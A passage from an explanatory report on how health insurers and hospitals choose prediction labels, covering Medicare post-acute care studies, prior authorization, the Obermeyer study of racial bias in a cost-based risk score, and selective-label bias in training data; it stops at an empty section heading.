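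The economists propose paying these hospitals at nursing-facility rates. That policy treats all patients alike, so it can be justified largely by the average effect of the care. But an insurer that refuses care to particular patients needs to know which of them the refusal would harm. An average effect of zero could mean that the care changed nothing, or that it saved ten patients in a thousand and killed ten others.

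### Shorter stays in nursing facilities

The largest comparison of shorter stays comes from private plans. *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* (Roy, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) began with 7.3 million patients hospitalized in 2015 or 2021. Medicare Advantage grew quickly between those years. The researchers looked for plan members in 2021 who resembled people in traditional Medicare in 2015. These members had probably joined because plans had spread, rather than because they were unusually healthy. The researchers then compared changes over the six years with changes among similar people in traditional Medicare.

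Nursing-facility stays shortened by 6.3 days more in the plans than in traditional Medicare, where the starting average was 35.5 days. Plan members did no worse. Relative to traditional Medicare, their readmission rate fell by 1.5 percentage points and their death rate by 0.3 points, and slightly more of them regained abilities such as bathing and dressing. This is good evidence that many stays in traditional Medicare are longer than necessary.

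The copayment study suggests the opposite. Medicare's 20 free days can span more than one stay, so a patient who used 8 of them last month starts paying the daily charge after 12 more. Werner and colleagues used this to find stays that ended early for financial reasons, and adjusted for patients who had used more days being somewhat sicker. Among 291,134 admissions, each day less in the nursing facility was associated with a 1.5 percentage point rise in readmissions within 30 days of leaving hospital. Because a readmission can cut a stay short, they also counted readmissions from the day patients left the nursing facility, and found a rise of 0.9 percentage points.

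If that applied to everyone, shortening stays by six days would have raised readmissions by several points, and Roy and colleagues would have seen the increase. The most likely explanation is that the two teams studied different people. Everyone in the copayment analysis had already used nursing-facility days in the same benefit period, and they averaged 5.9 chronic or serious conditions, compared with 3.6 among all admissions. Roy and colleagues excluded anyone who had been in a hospital or nursing facility in the previous 100 days, so their reassuring result leaves out patients much like those the other team found were harmed.

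Roy and colleagues may also have missed plan members who did badly, because they counted only people who kept the same type of coverage for 100 days after discharge or until death. Plan members tend to move to traditional Medicare after a serious illness, according to Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

For a typical patient, an extra day seems to bring little benefit for its price. The 2023 study by Werner and colleagues used differences in local Medicare Advantage enrolment, which affects how long everyone in the area stays, and found that another day slightly reduced readmissions but that the resulting savings didn't cover the day's cost. McKnight's, a trade publication for long-term care, quotes a study led by Brian McGarry of the University of Rochester in which leaving a week earlier did not affect rehospitalization for 98 percent of patients discharged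 early, which leaves 2 in every 100 for whom it did. At $680 a day, sending a hundred such patients home a week early would save about $476,000. A payer may think this worth two more hospital stays, but it still needs a way to recognise the two patients beforehand, which the 98 percent figure doesn't provide.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of patients. *Postacute Care Services Use and Outcomes* (Achola, Stevenson and Keohane, 2023) used a national survey that asked people whether their functioning had improved while they were receiving post-acute care. Of those in Medicare Advantage, 63.1 percent said yes, compared with 71.7 percent in traditional Medicare. The comparison doesn't adjust for Medicare Advantage members' somewhat poorer health, and many respondents had only outpatient therapy, so it doesn't overturn the results on nursing facilities. But readmission and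 death records would not show these losses.

Ohio provides a cleaner comparison for inpatient rehabilitation facilities. In 2016 the state's pension system stopped putting retired public employees into one mandatory Medicare Advantage plan, and about three-quarters of them moved to traditional Medicare. *Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Enrollees Who Switched to Traditional Medicare* (Huckfeldt, Shier and colleagues, 2024) followed those who had a stroke or a broken hip or leg. Their use of rehabilitation facilities started at 5 percent and rose by 9.7 percentage points relative to members of the same insurer's other Ohio plans. Readmissions within 30 days showed no clear change, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 3.1 points to a rise of 4.9. Because 12.1 percent of patients were readmitted before the switch, the study could have missed a reduction of a quarter. It also didn't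 measure whether patients recovered function, the main purpose of rehabilitation.

Many plans hire contractors to manage these stays, but no published study appears to isolate how a contractor or its software affects patients' health. Roy and colleagues say it is unclear which of the plans' methods explains the shorter stays. Huckfeldt and colleagues likewise couldn't tell whether plans judge each case or leave rehabilitation facilities out of their networks. A vendor that cites these studies to support its forecasting tool is relying on evidence about a whole insurance arrangement.

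### Prior authorization for drugs

The evidence on prior authorization is better, at least for prescription drugs. Medicare assigns many low-income people to a drug plan at random if they don't choose one, and plans differ in which drugs need approval. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) uses this random assignment to compare people whose plans restricted a drug with people whose plans covered it without requiring approval. These patients pay almost nothing for covered drugs, so price hardly affects the comparison.

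Requiring prior authorization for a drug cut its use by 26.9 percent. Roughly half of the patients deterred took a related drug instead, and the other half took none. The restrictions that plans imposed between 2007 and 2015 saved about $96 per person per year, or 3.6 percent of drug spending, and cost about $10 in paperwork, an estimate based on earlier studies of the cost per request. The American Economic Liberties Project's *New Economic Liberties Report Calls for Federal and State Bans* (2026), a press release from an advocacy group, puts the annual cost of prior authorization at $32.7 billion. Deciding whether to abolish prior authorization also requires an estimate of how much abolition would add to spending.

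It is unclear whether patients lost more than the remaining $86. Brot and colleagues estimated how much people would have been willing to pay for the drugs they went without. If the restrictions deterred only those who valued the drugs least, the loss is $55.53 per person per year, and prior authorization has a net benefit of about $30. The loss rises to $206.60 if they deterred people at random, which makes the net result a loss of about $121. Both figures may understate the loss, because people with little money can't pay much for a drug however badly they need it. The estimated effects on health were too imprecise to rule out either large harm or real improvement.

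These savings came from restrictions that insurers had aimed mainly at expensive drugs with few users. In a simulation that extended prior authorization to every unrestricted drug, the added paperwork cost more than the restrictions saved. On prior authorization forms, doctors explain why a patient needs the drug and what the patient has already tried. A model that scores requests from claims alone may lack that information, so it may not produce the same results. Random assignment makes the average result credible, but it doesn't identify which of the patients who went without a drug needed it.

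### Waste in the price and waste in the amount

Spending can also be excessive because the price is too high, even when every patient needs the care. Since January 2026, Medicare's WISeR pilot has required prior authorization, with AI-assisted review, for selected services in traditional Medicare in six states. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), from the US health-policy research organisation KFF, separates the price of these services from how much they are used.

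Nationally, Medicare's spending on them rose from $2.4 billion in 2019 to $12.3 billion in 2024. Nearly all the growth came from skin substitutes, products that cover severe or slow-healing wounds such as bedsores and diabetic foot ulcers. Spending on skin substitutes rose from $510 million to $10.3 billion, as the average price of a treatment rose from $2,300 to $21,200 and the share of people receiving them grew by 84 percent.

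Dividing spending by price gives about 222,000 treatments in 2019 and 486,000 in 2024. At the 2019 price, the 2024 treatments would have cost about $1.1 billion. Even if reviewers had blocked all the growth in volume, Medicare would still have spent about $4.7 billion at the 2024 price. KFF points out that prior authorization has no direct effect on prices. In 2026 Medicare also began paying a fixed rate of $127.28 per square centimetre for most of these products, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. It expects spending on them to fall by nearly 90 percent.

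A model trained to find fast-growing spending would flag patients with wounds, even though much of the growth came from the prices Medicare paid for the products. KFF did not assess whether the treatments were appropriate, so some of the added volume may also have been waste or fraud. Of the people who used any WISeR service in 2024, 86 percent had treatment for orthopaedic pain, where the average price rose by only 7 percent and the number of patients fell. These patients bear much of the burden of review. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, accepts that low-value care is a large problem but cites a report from a senator's office that some approvals in Washington State took 15 to 20 days instead of the promised three.

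The waste in long-term care hospitals also comes largely from excessive prices. Their patients did not spend significantly more days in care overall, but Medicare paid about three times as much per day.

### Testing a proposed waste label

Whoever proposes a waste label should be able to answer six questions before anyone trains a model on it. The table applies these questions to three labels.

| Question | "Previously denied" | "Stayed longer than similar patients" | "Long-term care hospital instead of nursing facility" |
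|---|---|---|---|
| Does the label specify the care and what would replace it? | No | No | Yes, for most patients |
| Does a study compare patients whose care differed for reasons other than their health? | No | Yes for length of stay, but not for this label | Yes, through hospital openings |
| Did the study cover the patients whom the model will score? | No study | Only in part, and results differ between groups | All but those who would have gone anyway, and some smaller groups |
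| Did it measure what the care is for, precisely enough to rule out serious harm? | No study | Readmission, but rarely function | Deaths, imprecisely, but not pain or function |
| Does it show which patients would lose nothing? | No | No; patients with long predicted stays gain most from another day | No |
| Is the problem the amount of care and not its price? | Unknown | Amount | Mostly price |

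The evidence on long-term care hospitals supports changing what Medicare pays, but not using a model to refuse individual patients. There is not enough evidence to use the other two labels for either purpose.

An insurer can collect the missing evidence if it is willing to give up some savings. Reviewers first choose one type of request and identify the ones they would refuse. The insurer leaves out any that meet the coverage rules, because it must pay for those anyway. It then approves a random half of the rest and follows the patients in both groups. Nobody loses care that they would otherwise have received. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in readmissions from 20 to 22 percent, the insurer needs about 6,500 patients in each group. A three-month pilot with a few hundred patients could easily miss harm of that size.

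## Choosing what the model predicts: the risk score that used cost for need

The best-documented case of a badly chosen label comes from care management. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial risk score that a large academic hospital used to pick patients for extra help. Vendors keep the details of such products private, so outside researchers can usually only guess how they work. This team had the score's inputs, its label, every patient's score, and the same patients' later bills and medical records. The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis.

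### The hospital, the score and its thresholds

The study covered primary care patients in the hospital's risk-based contracts between 2013 and 2015. These contracts shift some of the financial risk of patients' care from the insurer to the hospital, which gave the hospital its own reasons to watch spending. The researchers compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White and gave no other race or ethnicity. Because the hospital scored patients every year, many appear more than once, and the data contain about 100,000 patient-years. All the patients were insured, 71 percent through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare. Their average age was 51.

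Each year's score used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The manufacturer deliberately left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the year the score covered.

The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment in its care-management programme. It referred those between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their primary care doctors, who received background information and considered whether the programme would help. The hospital did not prompt doctors to consider the programme for patients below the 55th percentile.

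Health systems generally assume that patients with the greatest need will benefit most from such a programme, and the manufacturer used cost in place of need. The study tests only whether cost is a good substitute for need.

To run that test, the researchers needed a measure of health that wasn't based on spending, so they took one from the hospital's electronic records. Their main measure was the number of chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure, that were active during the year. They also used blood pressure and four laboratory results that track the severity of diabetes, high cholesterol, kidney failure and anaemia.

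### Equal costs, unequal health

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average spending in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Average spending, whole sample | $8,442 | $7,540 |
| Active chronic conditions, whole sample | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Outpatient visits per year, whole sample | 4.31 | 4.94 |
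| Emergency visits per year, whole sample | 0.35 | 0.19 |

An auditor who checked this score against its label, cost, would have passed it because it was well calibrated in both groups. Black and White patients with the same score later had about the same costs, within 3 or 4 percent at the two points in the table.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, they had 26.3 percent more chronic conditions. Blood tests also showed that their diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia were more severe at a given score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that these two differences imply death rates 7.6 percent and 30 percent higher,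 respectively, though they did not observe the deaths themselves.

The averages for the whole sample show how both findings can be true. Black patients had 58 percent more chronic conditions than White patients but only 12 percent more spending. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, and among those with the same specific conditions, it cost $1,144 less. Less was spent on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. That pattern would fit patients who got care after their illness had become severe.

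The study doesn't establish why equally ill Black patients received less care. Even insured patients may lack transport, time off work or childcare, and these obstacles fall more heavily on poorer patients. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust the health system less. The study cites a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

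Whatever its causes, the spending gap leads to label-choice bias, as with the two heart-failure patients whose costs differed. A Black patient has to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. The difference, in number of conditions, is roughly the spending gap divided by the amount each additional condition adds to spending. A more accurate cost model wouldn't help, and leaving out race didn't either, because last year's claims already reflect who tends to get little care. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the score using synthetic data that the 2019 team released, and found that it understated illness among the sickest patients of both races, by different amounts for each.

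### How the simulation reached 46.5 percent

Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those above the threshold for automatic enrolment. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated what that share would have been if Black and White patients at the threshold had been equally healthy.

The simulation compares the number of chronic conditions in a White patient above the 97th percentile threshold and a Black patient below it. If the White patient is at the 98th percentile with two conditions and the Black patient is at the 95th with five, the Black patient gets the place. The simulation repeats this with other pairs until the next two patients are equally ill. The number of places stays the same, but the Black share rises to 46.5 percent. In a sample of this size, about 3,000 patient-years lie above the threshold, so roughly 860 places would go from White patients to Black patients.

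The 46.5 percent figure, which news reports often repeated, is better read as a measure of how large the disparity was than as a forecast of what a better model would achieve. The simulation uses conditions that doctors recorded during the year the score was meant to predict, and no model could have had that data in advance. It also exchanges White patients only for Black ones. A hospital that ranked everybody by illness would bring in sick White patients from below the threshold too, so the Black share would rise by less. The team's experiments with other labels are more useful as a forecast.

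### Three models with different labels

The manufacturer's choice of cost as the label was conventional. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost summarises a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many data sets and needs no cleaning. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used risk models by how well they predicted cost. Predicting cost also partly fit the programme's purpose, because one of its aims was to save money and the patients with the highest future bills might offer the largest savings.

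But care management doesn't reduce every kind of spending. Obermeyer and colleagues note that it works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and that it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Total spending also includes planned surgery, which a care-management nurse has no reason to prevent.

The team therefore used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. None used race. The team trained each model on two-thirds of the sample and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

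| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding the outcome it had been trained on, but each also had some success with the others. The model trained on chronic conditions found nearly as much avoidable cost as the one trained on total cost. The Black share of the selected group, however, nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. A data team that looked only at the accuracy columns would miss this difference and might reasonably conclude that the choice of label hardly matters.

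For a hospital considering a change of label, 26.7 percent is a more realistic figure than 46.5, because a working model produced it from information available beforehand. The patients selected this way account for 12.1 percent of total spending instead of 16.5, but whether that is a loss depends on the programme's purpose. A hospital that mainly wants to forecast its bills should predict total cost, but a nurse who wants to help people control their diabetes doesn't need to know who is about to have an expensive knee replacement.

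The avoidable-cost model's label is still in dollars, but the model identified patients with more avoidable cost and more chronic illness than the total-cost model did, and it closed over half of the gap in the Black share between the other two models. Its label is also the closest of the three to the first measure in the invented hospital's specification, an unplanned admission or death. However, the label leaves out people who die without reaching hospital and gives more weight to admissions that cost more. A yes-or-no label for unplanned admission or death would avoid both problems, but the team didn't test one.

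Comparing labels doesn't have to take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that AEquity, a diagnostic tool, could identify the least biased of the same three labels from a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them Black.

### Whether doctors corrected the score

Doctors reviewed most of the patients the score flagged, so they could in principle have made up for its errors. Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether they did. The hospital enrolled patients in 1.3 percent of patient-years, and 19.2 percent of those enrolled were Black.

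The researchers then simulated other ways of filling the same places. If the hospital had kept its enrolment rate at each score percentile but chosen patients at random within it, 18.3 percent of those enrolled would have been Black, too small a difference from the actual share to distinguish from chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each percentile would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

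Judged by the number of active chronic conditions, the patients the hospital enrolled were no sicker than those the random draw would have chosen. The enrolled patients accounted for 3.3 percent of all such conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4 percent for the random draw and 6.4 percent if the hospital had chosen the sickest patients at each percentile.

This doesn't prove that the doctors judged badly. They may have favoured patients who seemed willing to take part, and the hospital's rules excluded some people, such as nursing-home residents. The researchers couldn't observe either factor. But a buyer relying on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes should ask for evidence that they do, because a doctor who sees one patient's file can't easily tell that the score ranks a whole group of patients too low.

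### The manufacturer's test and Optum's response

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found a similar result. By the company's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the company then kept the same patients, inputs and training method, but replaced future cost as the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and the test measured health. Still, the experiment shows that a company can remove most of this disparity without designing a new kind of model. The researchers kept working with the company without pay,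 hoping it would build a better label into a later version. They also offered other organisations free help, according to *Research Insights*, a summary from NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

The study didn't name the product. Press coverage, including KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019), identified the developer as Optum, the services arm of UnitedHealth Group, and New York regulators named the product as Impact Pro. Despite the joint experiment, Optum publicly called the researchers' conclusions and the hospital's use of the model "misleading", in a statement quoted in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. The company welcomed the finding that its model predicted cost well. It said the cost model was only one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, and the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

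Optum has a point about responsibility, because a tool sold as a cost forecast isn't defective for forecasting cost, and the hospital set the thresholds. Its appeal to doctors' judgment is much weaker. The hospital did involve doctors, yet the patients it enrolled differed little from a random draw, and it identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment on their score alone. Optum's defence also depends on buyers knowing that the score only forecasts cost. *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, an undated Optum product page, offers to identify the people "who will benefit most" from these programmes. A hospital manager who read that could reasonably think the score measured benefit.

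On 25 October 2019, the heads of New York's insurance and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, as Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* reports. They told the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. They also called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. UnitedHealth replied that the model was highly predictive of cost, as intended, and that the wider program used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care. New York doesn't appear to have published any outcome.

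Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker sent questions to the Federal Trade Commission, to the agency that runs Medicare, and to UnitedHealth Group, Blue Cross Blue Shield, Cigna, Humana and Aetna. According to *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, from Wyden's office, they asked the companies which algorithms they used and what safeguards they had against bias.

### Limits of the study

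The detailed results come from one academic hospital, where every patient had insurance and a primary care doctor. The manufacturer's national test makes it unlikely that the disparity was limited to that hospital, but the test covered only people with commercial insurance. Neither data set shows what happens among people on Medicaid or people who go in and out of coverage. The main comparison is also limited to Black and White patients. Obermeyer later argued in Senate testimony that the same problem affects anyone who gets less care than they need, including poorer and rural patients. That is plausible, but the 2019 study didn't measure it.

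The measure of health is also flawed because it counts only diagnosed chronic conditions. A person who rarely sees a doctor may have diabetes that nobody has found. If undiagnosed illness was more common among Black patients, the real disparity was larger than the reported one. The blood tests help, but they are another case of selective labels, because only patients whose doctors ordered them have results.

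Missing diagnoses matter more to someone building a replacement. A model trained on recorded conditions will underestimate the needs of people whose illnesses nobody has recorded, which is a milder form of the error caused by using cost as the label. A simple count of conditions also gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure, though a nurse could probably do far more for the patient with heart failure.

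The largest gap is between need and benefit. The study shows that the score passed over sicker patients, but not how much healthier those patients would have been with a place in the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues checked in several ways whether the programme had changed the health measures enough to distort their comparison, and ruled out a large effect. That makes the comparison more trustworthy, but it gives no reason to think patients benefited much from enrolling. A few months later, the Camden trial found no detectable reduction in readmissions among very high-need patients. A hospital that switches from predicting cost to predicting chronic conditions will offer its places more fairly by need, but it will still have to find out whether the programme works.

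### Cost labels since 2019

Nobody seems to have counted how many insurers and hospitals still choose patients by predicted cost, but the available evidence suggests that the practice continued after the controversy. Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told the Senate Finance Committee that the senators' letters had had a great impact, but that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. He also said that companies were presenting many cost predictors as predictors of "health risks" or "health needs". He gave no figures, but he is well placed to know because he has worked with federal regulators and state attorneys general on the subject. However, he also co-founded a company that evaluates algorithms.

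Six years after the study, a large public purchaser of care described much the same problem. Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme, requires its health plans to sort members by risk. The California Department of Health Care Services, in *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2025), reports that most plans have used their own mix of tools, many of them proprietary, and lists a focus on cost and past use of care among the faults of existing approaches. It warns that people with unmet needs can look "low risk" because they use so little care. The department was making the case for replacing these tools with its own, and it doesn't say how many plans rely on cost.

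California's replacement uses ten models, five for adults and five for children, and none predicts spending. Some predict bad outcomes such as a hospital admission, repeated emergency visits or death. Others predict that a member will miss care they probably need, such as primary care visits or asthma medicine, or will have no medical or pharmacy claims at all. One model for each age group predicts housing instability. A member at high risk in any of these areas counts as high risk overall, so a person who costs nothing can be near the top of the list, whereas a cost label would put them at the bottom. In the first version, missed care was one of the main reasons adults counted as high risk.

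The state limits the high-risk group to about 10 percent of members, because plans can't assess many more. In tests on past data, about 57 percent of the adults in that group had at least one of the predicted outcomes within a year, and the group contained 23 percent of all the adults who did. If the group is a tenth of adults, these figures imply that about a quarter of all adult members had such an outcome, so adults in the group were a little over twice as likely as average to have one. The outcomes range from death to missed dental care, which makes the result hard to interpret. For example, a healthy young man in the group counts as a correct prediction if he doesn't see a doctor all year, even if he had no reason to.

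The department checks that the models find a similar share of true cases in each racial and language group. This is a useful test of accuracy, but it relies on recorded outcomes, so it misses undiagnosed illnesses. The models also predict risk rather than benefit. According to the department's December update, *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document Summary* (2025), the requirement for plans to assess members identified as high risk would start no sooner than July 2026, so evidence on whether anyone's health improves will take longer.

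For some purposes, cost is still the right thing to predict. Medicare has to estimate what a plan's members will cost in order to pay the plan fairly. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* describes a new model for that task, called Franklin, which predicted cost far more accurately than Medicare's existing formula in every racial and ethnic group the researchers examined. Franklin also placed many more Black and Hispanic beneficiaries in the tenth of people with the lowest predicted costs. The existing formula put 10.1 percent of Black and 12.2 percent of Hispanic beneficiaries in that tenth. Franklin put 15.8 and 22.9 percent there, close to the shares whose actual costs were that low. Some of these people may have been in good health, and others may have gone without care they needed. If a plan used Franklin to choose patients for care management, any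 who had gone without care would be ranked last along with the healthy ones, and more reliably than under the existing formula.

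## How an accurate cost prediction produces harm

An accurate cost model can do harm when spending per unit of need differs between groups, as it did with the commercial risk score. It can also do so when earlier decisions distorted the records used to build it, or when total cost leaves out things patients value. Fixing one of these problems often does little to fix the others.

### Equal scores, unequal need

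Suppose that a patient's annual spending is proportional to need, at a rate that differs between groups:

cost = k × need

Here need is the number of active chronic conditions, and k is the average spending per condition in the patient's group. If a model predicts cost perfectly, a patient with score s has s ÷ k conditions. If k is $2,000 in group A and $1,600 in group B, a patient must have four conditions in group A and five in group B to reach an $8,000 cut-off.

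At any score s, patients in group B have 25 percent more conditions, because 2,000 ÷ 1,600 = 1.25. The difference in the number of conditions is s ÷ 1,600 − s ÷ 2,000, which grows with the score. It is one condition at $8,000 and two at $16,000, so under this formula the gap is largest among the sickest patients, whom care management is meant to find. Real spending doesn't follow a single rate per group, but the 25 percent figure is close to the 26 percent gap that Obermeyer and colleagues measured at the hospital's enrolment threshold.

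The gap in this calculation doesn't come from prediction error, so more data or a better algorithm can't close it. The remedy is a label closer to need. A developer could instead divide each prediction by the group's k, but estimating k requires measuring need in at least a sample of patients. One rate per group would also be wrong for many people, such as members of group B who live next door to a hospital. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) offer a more general correction that handles label error, treatment effects and selection together, but it also requires the developer to know in advance how the recorded outcome differs from the true one.

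### A causal account of label bias

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses a causal diagram to relate a label to the true outcome. Need causes spending, so spending is downstream of need. A downstream label is unbiased if, among people with the same need, it doesn't depend on their group. Spending fails this condition whenever k differs between groups.

Other labels are upstream, meaning they cause the outcome of interest. High blood pressure, for example, can lead to disability from a stroke. For an upstream label the condition is reversed, so among people with the same blood pressure, later disability should not depend on which group they belong to. It would if ambulances took longer to reach one group.

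The diagram determines what we can conclude from comparing groups. If the downstream label is unbiased, groups that differ on it at the same score also differ in true need. Equal averages are weaker evidence of equal need, because a noisy label can hide a real difference. If the label is biased, groups with equal averages usually have unequal need.

Mhasawade and colleagues tested this on the synthetic version of the hospital's data. They first trained a cost model without race as an input. At the 55th percentile, White patients had higher spending than Black patients with the same score, while Black patients had more chronic conditions. An analyst who trusted the spending label might try to correct the spending difference by adding race to the model. This made spending equal at that percentile but widened the gap in chronic conditions.

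Suppose groups A and B are the same size and equally ill, but spending is $2,000 per condition in group A and $1,600 in group B. A model whose only input is the number of conditions predicts $1,800 per condition for everyone, so equally ill patients get equal scores. Adding group membership as a second input makes the cost predictions perfect, but patients in group A then get higher scores than equally ill patients in group B.

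A developer can't tell from this account which labels are biased. Mhasawade and colleagues need at least one label that they can assume is unbiased, and they leave open how to proceed without one. They use the number of chronic conditions, although undiagnosed illness could bias that count too.

### Why more inputs can make the model worse

Inputs other than race can cause similar trouble. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove that when the label is a proxy, adding an input can make predictions of the true outcome less accurate. Developers usually add every input they have because they assume extra information can only help. The paper's simplest condition applies when the prediction changes linearly with the new input. Adding the input then reduces accuracy if, among people who are alike on the existing inputs, it rises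 with the label but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse.

Their main example is a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime, but distance from a clinic could have a similar effect in health care. Suppose two patients each have three recorded diagnoses, but one lives beside a clinic and the other lives an hour away. The nearby patient will probably make more visits and cost more next year. The distant patient received three diagnoses in only a few visits, so may well have other illnesses that no doctor has found. Among patients with the same recorded diagnoses, living nearby would be associated with higher cost and lower need. Adding distance to the model would therefore make it better at predicting cost but worse at ranking patients by need.

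Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also compared two cost models on the synthetic hospital data: one with all 150 available inputs, and one with 128, which left out past spending and demographic details and kept only measures of current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every programme size, as well as more Black patients. Both models predicted cost, so a hospital that can't yet change what its model predicts may still gain by removing inputs that describe past spending.

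Adding inputs to a model generally helps if the label differs from need only by random error unrelated to the inputs, so small models are not always better. A developer can calculate from ordinary records how a new input relates to cost, but needs a sample with measured need, or an explicit assumption, to judge how it relates to need.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared biased labels with the more familiar problem of too few training records from a disadvantaged group. Using seven data sets, two of them medical images, they removed some of the group's records, changed some of its favourable labels to unfavourable, and varied how strongly the inputs revealed group membership. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Missing records did less damage than researchers commonly assume, while biased labels combined with inputs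 that revealed group membership could do far more. A vendor that responds to concerns about bias by collecting more records from the group may therefore leave the larger problem in place.

### Records that depend on earlier decisions

Selective labels are one reason past denials are a poor guide to waste, and they can even reverse a model's ranking of patients. Let X be the model's inputs, let Y be 1 if a patient is ill, and let S be 1 if a doctor ordered the test that reveals the illness. The hospital wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of illness among all patients with those inputs. A model trained on tested patients instead estimates P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1), which can rank patients in the opposite order.

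Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal electrocardiogram (ECG), and 100 of them have heart disease that an ECG can't detect. Doctors notice worrying symptoms in most of those 100, so they test 90 of them, along with 90 of the 900 who are not ill. Half of the tested patients are ill. Another 1,000 patients have an abnormal ECG, and 300 of them are ill. Doctors test 90 percent of the ill patients in this group and 90 percent of the rest, so 30 percent of those tested are ill. A model that uses only ECGs and learns only from tested patients will estimate the risk of heart disease at 50 percent for a normal ECG and 30 percent for an abnormal one, when the true rates are 10 and 30 percent.

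*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports such a reversal in emergency-department records. The researchers trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive test, to predict who would receive a stent or bypass. When they paired catheterized patients who received one with those who didn't, the models gave the treated patient the higher score in 74 to 77 percent of pairs. They then paired patients who had a major cardiac event within 30 days with those who didn't, among people who had received neither catheterization nor a stress test. The models gave the patient who had the event the higher score in only 38 to 48 percent of these pairs, which is worse than chance.

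The comparison is inexact because the two groups' outcomes were different. But models trained on types of heart attack that are easier to see on an ECG correctly ranked 68 to 71 percent of pairs among the same untested patients. The ECGs therefore contained useful information about the outcome, and the first three models had learned a misleading pattern from the tested patients.

An insurer's records of approved care could mislead a model in the same way. Suppose reviewers approve a long stay for a patient with an ordinary-looking file only when a nurse phones to explain an unrecorded problem. Those patients will be sicker than their files suggest, and a model trained on their outcomes will overestimate the risk for everyone else with a similar file. If reviewers instead approve only patients they can see are doing well, the model will underestimate the risk for the others.

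Some data teams make a further mistake by treating untested patients as healthy. Suppose that in each of two groups, 20 of every 100 patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If doctors test 90 percent of the sick patients in the first group and 60 percent in the second, the records will show 18 cases per 100 patients in the first group and 12 in the second. Chang and Wiens (2024) call this disparate censorship in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*. Their method estimates the missing labels, and in tests on synthetic and clinical data it reduced the bias without making the model worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

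Statistical corrections work only if the records contain the reasons for the earlier decisions. In simulations by Schubert and colleagues, giving more weight to tested patients who resembled untested ones on the model's inputs did not prevent the reversal. Weighting by the true chance of being tested prevented it, but that chance depended on information the model didn't have. Insurers seldom have a full record of why their reviewers approved each case. Random approvals, like those proposed for testing a waste label, avoid the problem because they don't depend on the reviewers' reasons.

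### How retraining can shorten stays

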